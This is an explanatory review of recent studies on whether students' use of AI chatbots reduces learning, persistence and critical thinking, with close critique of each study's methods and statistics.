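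### Word problems and graphs

A study from the United States avoids the problem of recalled dates because it doesn't rely on students to report anything. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year, to compare two kinds of problem. A word problem, such as one about mixing two solutions, is all text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read and manipulate a plot on the screen, which is much harder to hand over to a chatbot. A new curriculum or a weaker year group should affect both kinds of problem, whereas copying from a chatbot should mainly affect the word problems.

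The records cover 3.2 million attempts at problems between summer 2015 and summer 2025. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less and less time on word problems, while time on graph problems stayed about the same. By the eleventh quarter after the release, time spent on word problems relative to graph problems had fallen 26.9% among college students, 31.3% in high school courses and 9% in middle school. There was no detectable change in grade 5, where pupils are about ten.

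Those percentages are the values at the end of a fitted trend, not averages over the whole period. A plain before-and-after comparison gives a fall of about 10% in college and 14% in high school. Before ChatGPT, the trend ran slightly the other way, with older students getting slower at word problems compared with graphs. If that earlier trend would have continued without ChatGPT, the true fall is larger than the estimates.

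Rismanchian and colleagues checked whether students had simply become better at word problems by looking at a separate ALEKS test, which more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in maths courses. Some students take it at a campus testing centre with a supervisor, and others take it at home without one. Across 12.2 million response times, unsupervised students became 11.6% faster at word problems relative to graph problems, while supervised students did not change, give or take about 3%. If students had really become quicker, both groups would have sped up, so this is strong evidence that many use AI for word problems when nobody is watching. The change had not shown up in surveys of American high schools, where about as many pupils admitted to cheating after ChatGPT as before.

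### From less study time to fewer correct answers

Evidence that students also learned less comes from a much smaller set of answers. The placement test normally chooses each question based on the student's earlier answers, which would distort comparisons over time. But it picks about one question in 30 at random, and the researchers had 6,698 answers to these random questions from supervised students between mid-2020 and the end of 2025.

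They measured the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. After ChatGPT's release, the logarithm of the odds on word problems fell by 0.0260 every quarter-year, relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters this gives:

exp(11 × −0.0260) = exp(−0.286) ≈ 0.75

The odds therefore fell by 25%, but the success rate fell by fewer than 25 percentage points. A student with a 70% chance of a correct answer has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Reducing those odds by a quarter gives 1.75, which is a chance of 1.75 ÷ 2.75, or about 64%, a loss of about six percentage points. Allowing for the margin of error, the new success rate could be anywhere from 57% to just under 70%, so the true loss may be very small.

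Among unsupervised students, the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same student from 70% to about 81%. Rismanchian and colleagues say they can identify no explanation other than AI for a fall under supervision and a rise without it. But the rise and the fall could have separate causes. The rise almost certainly comes from students using AI during the test, which doesn't explain why supervised students did worse. Supervised students may have learned less because they had practised with a chatbot. Or they may have been weaker readers, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graph problems, and many of them had missed lessons during the pandemic. The trends for word and graph problems had not differed before ChatGPT, which counts against the reading and pandemic explanations, but the records of correct answers start only about two years before its release.

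The statistical evidence is also weaker than for study time. In one check, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" among the questions 1,000 times. About 6% of the shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one. When they shuffled labels only among questions of similar difficulty, about 3% did.

The fall in study time and the fall in correct answers also come from different groups of students, so the data do not show whether the students who rushed through word problems with AI went on to fail supervised tests. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though the company has little to gain from a finding that students skip the work on its platform. The change in how students study is well established. A loss of learning is plausible and agrees with the Chinese results, but these data alone cannot establish it.

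### Lower PISA scores among pupils who use AI

PISA covers many countries but tests each pupil only once. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that pupils who never or almost never used AI to draft texts for writing assignments scored 509 in science, while those who did so daily or almost daily scored 481. The 28-point gap, after adjusting for family background, is worth about a year and a half of schooling. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, reports similar gaps for using AI to summarise texts and research new topics. His *PISA 2025* (2026) puts the typical difference at around 20 points, or about one year of schooling.

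A gap like this can appear even if AI has no effect on learning. Suppose 50 strong pupils would all score 520 and 50 weak pupils would all score 460, whether or not they used a chatbot. If 10 of the strong pupils and 30 of the weak ones have AI draft their essays, the 40 users will average 475 and the 60 non-users 500, a 25-point gap that exists only because more of the weak pupils used AI.

PISA cannot rule this out, because it has no record of how well pupils did before they started using AI. Schleicher accepts that struggling pupils may rely on it more. Adjusting for family background doesn't solve the problem, since pupils from prosperous homes can struggle too, and frequent users tend to come from better-off families. The Chinese study is more informative because it compares pupils' marks with their own earlier marks.

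The rest of the PISA results don't suggest that more AI use simply means less learning. The OECD found that pupils who used a chatbot about weekly "to help me learn" scored about as well as pupils who never did, while those who used it daily or only occasionally scored lower. For summarising and research, pupils who used AI moderately often did better than those who used it once or twice a year. If each use slightly reduced learning, the occasional users should have scored higher than the weekly or moderate users. More likely, these groups contain different kinds of pupils.

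The gap reverses in some places. Pupils who used AI to draft their writing at least weekly scored 29 points lower in Canada and 36 lower in New Zealand, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 higher in Macao. The PISA data cannot show whether this is because pupils in Thailand and Macao use AI more productively or because stronger pupils there are more likely to use it.

### Did chatbots cause the fall in reading scores?

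The OECD (2026) reports that average reading scores fell by 28 points across OECD countries between 2015 and 2025, and maths scores by 22. About 14 of the 28 points in reading had already been lost by the 2022 tests, before ChatGPT came out in November of that year, so chatbots cannot have caused that part of the fall. The OECD also notes that results in many countries had begun to weaken before the pandemic.

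Schleicher also compared PISA with PIRLS, an international reading test taken mainly by nine- and ten-year-olds. Most of the falls in PISA reading scores followed earlier falls in PIRLS. Some of the children who took PIRLS in 2016 were old enough for PISA in 2022, so at least part of their difficulty with reading began in primary school, years before they could have used ChatGPT. Schleicher suggests other causes, including time on screens, less reading for pleasure and more absence from school, but the data don't prove any of them.

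Chatbots could still have made matters worse. The decline in reading scores has sped up, from about 11 points between 2018 and 2022 to 14 points between 2022 and 2025. But science scores were stable between 2022 and 2025, after falling for more than a decade. If AI were reducing learning in general, science scores should have fallen too, unless something else was pushing them up.

These averages also give a rough idea of whether the Chinese losses could apply elsewhere. The average maths score fell by 9 points between 2022 and 2025. It would have fallen by about 39 points if the 46% of pupils in OECD countries who use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn had each lost 0.84 standard deviations (about 84 PISA points), as in the Chinese monthly exams.

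The Chinese entrance exams are a fairer comparison than the monthly ones because, like PISA, they test skills built up over years rather than last month's lessons. The average loss in the entrance exams, 7%, is about a quarter of an SD on the single-subject scale for maths. The same calculation gives a fall of about 11 points, close to the actual fall. That doesn't show chatbots caused it, as maths scores were already falling before 2022. But the PISA results could be consistent with a loss the size of the average entrance exam loss, whereas they would be very hard to reconcile with one as large as in the monthly exams.

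## How can finishing work with AI stop a skill from forming?

Students learn a skill mostly by going through its steps themselves, and a finished answer lets them skip those steps. Psychologists knew long before chatbots that making practice easier can improve students' immediate performance but reduce how much they remember later. Recent experiments with AI have found losses of this kind within an hour, although some participants may have done worse mainly because they lost patience.

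### Between the question and the answer

Suppose a pupil has to solve 2x + 3y = 12 and x − y = 1. She is stuck at first, then recalls from yesterday's lesson that she can replace x with y + 1. She writes 2y + 1 + 3y = 12, which gives y = 2.2 and x = 3.2. When she puts these numbers back into the first equation, she gets 13 instead of 12, so she rereads her lines and sees that she doubled the y but not the 1. The corrected line, 2y + 2 + 3y = 12, gives y = 2 and x = 3, and next time she is more likely to multiply everything in the bracket.

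If she photographs the problem instead, a chatbot will give her x = 3 and y = 2, with every line of working correct. She hasn't had to choose a method, remember it or find her own mistakes. She may understand each line and still be unable to solve the next problem herself.

Remembering something strengthens the memory more than reading it again does, an effect known as retrieval practice. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had one group of students read a short passage over four study periods. A second group read it for one period and spent the next three writing down what they could remember. Five minutes later the first group recalled 83% of the passage and the second 71%. After a week the first group recalled 40% and the second 61%.

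People also remember what they produce better than what they are given, which psychologists call the generation effect. In experiments by Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf in 1978, people who had to think of a word from a clue, such as a synonym of "rapid" beginning with f, remembered it better than people who read the pair "rapid, fast".

Robert Bjork calls obstacles like these "desirable difficulties". They slow practice and make it look less successful, but they help people remember more later. Rismanchian and colleagues explain the exam losses in the Turkish trial in much the same way.

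Difficulty helps a student learn only if she can overcome it. A beginner who doesn't know where to start gains little from struggling alone, and many experiments have found that beginners learn more from studying worked solutions. A chatbot's solution can be a good worked example if the student studies it and then tries a similar problem without help, but she gets none of that practice if she stops as soon as she has the answer.

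### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5 in a panel beside the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so participants could get each one by typing "answer?". Then the panel disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

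People who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems, while people who never had it solved 73%, a gap of 0.42 SD. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% against 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could reach three by copying. Together with an attention check, this rule removed only 6 of the 191 people with AI but 41 of the 163 without it. The study therefore compared nearly everyone in the AI group with the better three-quarters of the group without AI.

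The second trial avoided this by testing all 667 participants on three easy problems before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 0.19 standard deviations. People who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, and the rest solved 77%. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could easily be due to chance.

The third trial replaced fractions with reading questions like those in the SAT, an American college entrance test. On the last three questions, people who had done the first five with AI got 76% right and skipped 8%, while those who had worked alone got 89% right and skipped 1%.

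In both fraction trials, one of the three final problems exactly repeated an earlier one. People who had worked it out themselves the first time had an obvious advantage. Practice is supposed to help in this way, but it means the test partly measured how well people remembered that problem.

### Less skill, or less patience?

In each trial, the increase in skipped problems was about half as large as the drop in correct answers. In the first trial, people who had used AI solved 16 percentage points fewer problems and skipped 9 points more. People would have got some of the skipped problems wrong anyway, so skipping explains at most about half of the drop.

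Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. After a few minutes of instant answers, ordinary work may feel unusually slow. People who never work alone also don't find out what they can manage, so they may stop at problems they could have solved.

A simpler explanation is that losing a useful tool is annoying. To allow for this, the researchers gave the groups without AI a panel of tips in the second and third trials, and removed it when the other groups lost the AI. But losing a few tips is a much smaller loss than losing an AI that can answer any question. The tips in the reading trial may also have helped, because they included advice such as eliminating the wrong answers first. Annoyance at losing the AI could still explain part of the effect. If so, that part might wear off within the hour, but nobody tested the participants again later.

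Participants had also been told that they would earn about three dollars whatever they did, so they had less reason to keep trying than a pupil in an exam. The trials are good evidence that people do worse immediately after about ten minutes of AI help, but they don't show whether months of it make anyone less persistent.

At the end of the second trial, people in the AI group reported how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, which is 0.29 SD better than the first group and about as well as the people who never had AI.

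These people chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not be why they did better. The groups had scored about the same on three easy problems at the start, but such a short test could miss real differences. The 12% who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without access. They were probably already better at fractions or more interested in them.

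### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once. In one task, the programmers had to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran. Half of them had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. After working for up to 35 minutes, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

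Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the average quiz scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which is still large (0.74 standard deviations). The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance. However, they all completed both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

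The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio starts a task or waits for it to finish, so programmers had to understand these steps to fix them. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding faults in code, as we would expect if people learn by correcting their own mistakes.

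Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
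| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The programmers who asked for explanations did about as well as those who worked without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny, the best score came from two people, and stronger programmers may have chosen to ask more questions.

The four people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code took the longest and scored the lowest. In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a software developer who blogs as jenniferplusplus sees this as a reason to doubt that time and errors explain the difference in learning. But these four passed their errors to the AI, so they didn't work out for themselves what had gone wrong. Nine people put in the wrong kind of extra effort, typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it, and scored no better for it.

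### How much can a one-hour experiment show?

jenniferplusplus also argues that the two groups were too different to compare. The programmers without AI were racing a clock without the automatic code completion they would normally have, while the assistant could fill in those details for the others. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison of speed. It is less of a problem for the quiz, because a handicap should have lowered the scores of the group without AI, and that group did better.

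A more serious weakness is the timing of the quiz. *Opinionated Read*, a blog post about the study, points out that questions asked straight after a task measure recall, which may not be the same as skill. It also raises the question of how the programmers would have done a day or a week later, or on another task. The group without AI may also have had a head start, since six of its members got full marks on a short test of related knowledge beforehand, compared with three in the AI group.

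The instructions probably also encouraged the programmers to delegate to the AI. The programmers knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers had told them to work as fast as possible and paid everyone the same. Someone who expected to use Trio at work for the next year might read the AI's code more carefully.

Shen and Tamkin's small study is more reliable than the larger trials with fractions in one respect, because it checked whether people followed the instruction not to use AI. In early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin changed recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. In the larger trials, Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside help and required answers as fractions to discourage calculators. If some people in those trials' no-AI groups cheated on the final problems, the measured loss from using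 AI would be too large.

### Why students may not notice

A clear solution is easy to follow, and people tend to mistake that ease for knowledge. Recognising that a line of algebra is right is much easier than producing it. In Roediger and Karpicke's study, which didn't involve AI, students who only reread a passage expected to remember it best but remembered the least a week later.

The Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot didn't notice their loss either. Those with the guided version thought they had done better than their classmates, though their exam marks were about the same (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*). They had just solved far more practice problems than usual, which must have felt like progress.

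Students at Middlebury failed to notice a gain from AI. Contractor and Reyes asked them to rate their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10. The average rose from about 1.5 to 4.8 whether or not they had AI, even though those with AI then scored higher on the test. To judge AI's effect on their learning, students in both places would have needed to know how much they would have learned otherwise, which they couldn't observe.

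After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked the students how much difference AI had made, or would have made, to their scores. Students who had not been allowed to use it guessed that it would have added 25.5 percentage points. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0, close to the measured 3.9. Perhaps trying the tool and then taking a test without it gave them a more realistic view. But a third of the students who were allowed to use ChatGPT never opened it, so they had good reason to answer "no difference". Both groups also greatly underestimated their own scores, guessing about 37% when the average was 51%, so they were not good judges of their knowledge in general.

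In a survey after the quiz, the programmers who had used AI reported learning less than the others did, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. They had just struggled for up to 25 minutes to answer questions about their own code, whereas a pupil who copies her homework isn't tested on it until the exam.

### When the next topic needs the last one

A missed skill matters more if later lessons depend on it. To solve x/3 + 1/4 = 5/6, a pupil has to subtract 1/4 from 5/6. If she can rearrange equations but never learned to subtract fractions, she will get it wrong and may conclude that she is bad at algebra. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly for this reason, citing research in which children who struggled with fractions later had more difficulty with maths.

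Small gaps can add up quickly when a problem draws on several topics. Suppose a problem needs one step from each of five earlier topics, and a pupil has a 90% chance of getting each step right. She will solve the whole problem 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If copying her homework has reduced her chance on each step to 75%, she will solve it only 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

She then has more reason to ask the chatbot for the answer, and she starts the next topic less prepared. Something similar happened to four of the programmers within half an hour. They began by asking the assistant questions, ended up having it write all the code, and scored about as badly as those who had delegated the work from the start.

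It is uncertain how far this goes in real schools. The calculation assumes that the pupil never catches up, but teachers go back over old topics and a bad exam result can make her revise. In the Chinese county, exam losses grew for about six months and then levelled off, so the gap doesn't seem to keep widening. The link between early fractions and later maths may also exist partly because the same children find both hard. Liu and colleagues warn that years of daily AI use could do damage that is hard to reverse, but their experiments lasted only about 15 minutes.

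### Do students still need the skill?

Some skills aren't worth the practice. Few people can still work out a square root by hand, and this rarely matters because calculators do it instantly. If AI will always be available to write code or solve equations, a student who can't do so without it may have lost nothing important.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but says engineers are paid to deliver working software. He adds that someone who learns less from each task could still learn more overall by completing more tasks. The quiz results allow a rough estimate of how much faster that person would have to be. Programmers who had AI write all their code scored 39%, against 67% for those without AI, so they would need to complete about 1.7 times as many tasks to learn as much, but they were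 only about 1.3 times as fast. Newer coding tools may well be fast enough, but they also leave the programmer less to do, so Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from each task.

The comparison with calculators works less well for school pupils. A pupil using a calculator still has to read the problem and decide which numbers to multiply, whereas a chatbot can do all of it. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a similar distinction between using a tool to help one's reasoning and adopting its judgement as one's own. A skill that a machine performs better can still be worth learning as a step towards another, as fractions are for algebra.

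People also need some knowledge to tell when an answer is wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers deliberately used an AI model that usually got these questions wrong. With its advice, people's accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

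That experiment was designed to make the AI fail, and current models rarely get school maths wrong. As they improve, the need to check routine answers becomes a weaker reason to learn how to produce them. jenniferplusplus doubts that people can check AI-written code by reading it, because there is too much of it, and recommends extensive automatic tests instead. But whoever writes those tests still has to understand what the program should do, and jenniferplusplus agrees that this understanding remains essential.

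Working with an AI also doesn't necessarily teach people to judge for themselves. In a month-long study by the MIT Media Lab, 67 people used a chatbot to identify misinformation. They did better while they had its help, but they didn't necessarily get better at identifying misinformation alone, and some got worse the more they used the chatbot.

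## Does using AI weaken critical thinking?

People often think less critically than they could while using AI. In experiments, many accept a chatbot's wrong answer to a question they would have got right alone. It is much less clear that this becomes a habit, and there is hardly any direct evidence on whether people's ability to think critically declines.

### Less thinking, a habit or a lost ability

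Researchers define critical thinking in several ways. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that a panel of experts agreed on, which combines openness to other explanations and points of view with scepticism about evidence and claims. If a student reads that pupils who eat breakfast get better marks, she shows scepticism by asking how anyone knows this, and openness by considering that something else about families who serve breakfast may explain the marks.

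Some researchers measure critical thinking with a questionnaire in which students rate how often they do it. Others give students a test that requires it. Questionnaires are quicker, but they record only what students believe about their own thinking.

The claim that AI weakens critical thinking can mean that people put less thought into a task when they use AI, that they get into the habit of relying on it, or that over time they become worse at thinking without it. Evidence that people put less thought into a task with AI does not show that they have become worse at thinking, though news reports often treat it as if it did.

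### Essays written under an EEG cap

The study most responsible for this fear is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people, most of them students at universities around Boston, while they wrote essays. They randomly assigned 18 people to write with ChatGPT, 18 to use web search without AI answers, and 18 to use no tools. Everyone attended three sessions and had 20 minutes in each to write about a question from the SAT, such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support.

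The participants wore a headset with 32 electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The researchers used the recordings to estimate connectivity, roughly how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another. Overall, connectivity was strongest in people writing without tools, weaker in those using web search and weakest in those using ChatGPT.

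After each session, the researchers asked everyone to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group did so correctly.

| Session | ChatGPT | Web search | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |

The zero in the first row made headlines, but the next two rows are better evidence on whether harm builds up. The question surprised participants in the first session. From the second session on they expected it, and most ChatGPT users could answer it. If using ChatGPT had been steadily damaging their memory, the gap between them and the other participants should have grown. It seems more likely that they paid little attention to the text until they had a reason to.

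Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and wrote again about one of their earlier topics. The nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, while the other nine, who had previously written alone, used it for the first time in the study. Only three of the former ChatGPT users recognised all three of their earlier topics, compared with all nine of the others. This is some evidence that people remember less of work they delegated.

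The nine former ChatGPT users also had weaker connectivity than the group without tools had reached in its second and third sessions. Kosmyna and colleagues saw this as a sign of "cognitive debt", meaning that relying on AI saves effort now but leaves people less critical, less creative and easier to manipulate later. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992 to describe the future burden of releasing software code before it is ready.

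The fourth session is weak evidence of such a debt. The former ChatGPT users were writing without tools for the first time in the study, so the fairest comparison is with the first session of the group without tools. Their connectivity was higher than that group's was in its first session, though they had the advantage of a familiar topic. Teachers also gave their unaided essays high marks. The study ran for four months, but they had used ChatGPT in it for only three 20-minute essays, an hour in total.

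### What weaker connectivity means

Writing an essay and choosing between paragraphs on a screen are different activities, so the brain recordings should differ. Weaker connectivity is consistent with ChatGPT users doing less of the work themselves, but it doesn't measure how much anyone learned and isn't a sign of damage.

Low brain connectivity may not be a reliable sign of low effort. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues point out in their comment on the study (2026) that connectivity can also vary with attention, strategy or motivation. Kosmyna and colleagues themselves interpreted it in more than one way. When connectivity fell between sessions among people using web search, they suggested that the brain had become more efficient at a familiar task.

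The statistics are also weak. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 tests comparing electrode pairs. With the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of 1,000 tests would look significant by chance alone. They corrected for this, but the critics could not tell how consistently. By one count, the ChatGPT group even had more significant connections than the group without tools in one frequency band.

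The small sample is less of a problem for the first quoting test, where the gap was 0 against 16. The critics instead object that reciting a sentence is a poor test of understanding. The researchers also asked participants to summarise their arguments, which would have been a better test, but didn't report the results.

The paper contradicts itself about the fourth session. In its results section, seven of the nine former ChatGPT users correctly quoted the essay they had written without it, compared with one of the nine people now using ChatGPT. The discussion section swaps the two figures, so it is unclear whether the former users' recall recovered as soon as they wrote for themselves, as the results section implies, or whether they still struggled to remember their work, as the discussion implies.

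Kosmyna and colleagues warned of "a likely decrease in learning skills" in their paper, but have since become more cautious. On the project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they describe the findings as preliminary and refer only to "potential changes".

### Surveys of students and workers

Surveys cover far more people and ordinary coursework. In spring 2025, Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 students of science, technology, engineering and maths at five North American universities. Students who used AI more in their coursework reported less critical thinking, less reflection on their own understanding and less need to know why something works. The link with critical thinking was −0.41, which predicts that a student whose AI use is one standard deviation above average will be at about the 34th percentile for critical thinking, compared with the 50th for a student with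 average use. The link was stronger for reflection (−0.66) and weaker for the need to know why something works (−0.21).

Choudhuri and colleagues think that students who keep handing problems to AI do so more and more automatically, become less able to work alone, and then need the AI more. That is plausible, but the data would look the same if students' thinking habits affected their AI use instead. A student who habitually questions claims is likely to question a chatbot's claims too, so she may trust it less and use it less. Something else could also cause both heavy AI use and weak critical thinking. For example, a student who hates her statistics course may give the assignments to a chatbot and also admit that she rarely wonders why the methods work.

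A one-time survey can't separate these explanations because it doesn't record which came first. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, not causes, and recommend following students over time.

Some questionnaires make the problem worse by combining AI use and avoidance of thinking in the same question. *Is AI changing how students learn and think?* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a six-question scale that researchers tried out on 144 university students in Hong Kong. In one question, students report whether they use AI for assignments to avoid thinking too hard. A student who agrees gives her reason for using AI, but the researchers still don't know whether she thought harder before she had it. Students with high scores had more negative attitudes to learning, but the researchers found no meaningful link between scores and engagement.

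Discussions of this question often cite two other surveys. Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking. This correlation also doesn't show that using AI caused the lower scores. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about particular tasks they had done with AI. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. Choudhuri and colleagues describe this as a shift from reasoning for themselves to evaluating what the AI had produced. The finding is about effort during a task, and some of the reduced effort may be sensible, since people can reasonably be more confident in AI, and check it less, on tasks it does well.

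Studies that test people's unaided judgement after weeks or months of AI use would be much more informative, but there are very few. The MIT Media Lab's misinformation study did this, but with few people and for only a month. Liu and colleagues found that people gave up on more problems after losing AI help, but they measured this only over the next few minutes. Outside education, Shaw and Nave, two researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, cite research reporting that doctors who perform endoscopies can become worse at diagnosis without AI after repeatedly relying on its recommendations. That is the kind of decline people fear, but in a specialised visual skill that the doctors already had.

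### Accepting a wrong answer

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people stop to check an answer that feels right. In its best-known question, people must work out the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

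*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people took an adapted version of the test. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. People with access consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they did 25 percentage points better than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong.

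The 15-point loss is important because it means many people gave wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. They could have ignored the chatbot, so wrong advice should have done them little harm if they had checked its answers as carefully as their own. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no checking. They distinguish it from ordinary cognitive offloading, in which the person remains in charge of the reasoning.

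Hurrying people did not change the basic pattern. Paying them for each correct answer and immediately telling them whether they were right did not change it either, although this may have made them somewhat less likely to accept the chatbot's mistakes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also found an effect that persisted when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

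However, following a chatbot without checking can be a reasonable policy. If it is right with probability p, the first experiment's figures give an average change in accuracy, in percentage points, of:

25p − 15(1 − p) = 40p − 15

This is positive whenever p is above 0.375. If the gain and loss stayed the same, people would do better with a chatbot that was right only 40% of the time than they would alone, and they would gain 23 points with one that was right 95% of the time. Someone who knows this has good reason to save effort by not checking. The experiments therefore show that people often don't scrutinise AI answers, but not that they have lost the ability to scrutinise them. The experiments also measured people's answers only while the chatbot was available, so they can't show whether anyone reasoned worse afterwards.

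Accepting an AI's answer without reading it is less reasonable for a student, because even when the answer is right, she gets no practice in judging it.

### A trial with better results

The most encouraging evidence comes from a randomised trial with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) gave some classes ChatGPT, some a short lesson in causal reasoning, some both and some neither. The lesson, a game of 12 questions about policies in an imaginary city, taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold, and say when it might not.

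All the students then wrote up to 180 words advising the university on how to get alumni to notice and buy its branded merchandise. A student who had learned the lesson well might have argued that a 25th-anniversary collection would sell because reunions make people nostalgic, but that recent graduates would ignore it.

On a scale from 1 to 5, students with neither ChatGPT nor the lesson scored about 2.1, and ChatGPT raised this by 0.86 points. The lesson on its own did not raise grades and may have lowered them slightly, but it improved students' reasoning. Those who had taken it explained more often why their ideas should work (by about 0.55 SD) and when they might fail (0.85 SD), and they came up with a wider range of ideas. ChatGPT on its own did not increase either kind of explanation, though it made arguments more coherent. Students with both had the higher grades and kept the benefits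 of the lesson.

The lesson didn't improve grades, probably because the marking scheme rewarded standard marketing advice. Answers that explained mechanisms or named conditions for failure got lower marks than otherwise similar answers. A teacher who used this scheme would have concluded that the lesson in critical thinking had failed.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) presents the trial as evidence that ChatGPT and critical thinking complement each other. It adds that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT", because they still had to decide what to ask and what to keep. The trial doesn't establish this, since a student could have pasted in the task, told ChatGPT to explain why each idea would work and when it would fail, and submitted the result. Asirvatham and colleagues believe students did use the skill themselves, but acknowledge that their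 design doesn't trace how students reached their answers.

Students who had ChatGPT could use it for all the graded work, and the researchers did not give them a later task without it. The researchers write that they "cannot say" whether students learned anything or just got better text. A second case the following week, without ChatGPT, would have helped settle this. The trial therefore shows that students performed better with ChatGPT, but leaves open how using it affects their ability to think without it.

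OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since it sells ChatGPT Edu, the version the students used. Two of the 12 authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, a third worked on the study while employed there, and a fourth was a paid contractor. But the researchers registered their plan in advance, and they report results unfavourable to ChatGPT, such as its failure to improve reasoning about mechanisms. The trial has other weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students, and with only 13 classes, one unusual class could have affected the results considerably. They also used an AI model to score students' reasoning, based on the same features the lesson had just taught.

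### Does AI make students' work more alike?

If many students let the same chatbot do their thinking, their work will probably become more alike. Jocelyn Leitzinger, who teaches business at the University of Illinois Chicago, asked her students to describe discrimination they had witnessed. She recalls in Dawn's *‘Writing is thinking’* (2025) that the victim in many of the stories was a woman named Sally. In the MIT study, ChatGPT users' essays on the same topic were more alike than those of people who used no tools. But the essays of people who used web search were also more alike, so part of the effect may come from looking things up in the same place.

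Several earlier experiments also found that using AI made people's work more alike. Asirvatham and colleagues cite two of them. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI made individual writers' work more creative but narrowed the range of ideas across writers, and Padmakumar and He (2024) found that argumentative essays became more alike when people wrote them with a language model. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an experiment in which novice designers used Midjourney, an AI image generator. Their designs varied less than those of people who used an ordinary image search or no aid, and they often copied details from the AI's pictures.

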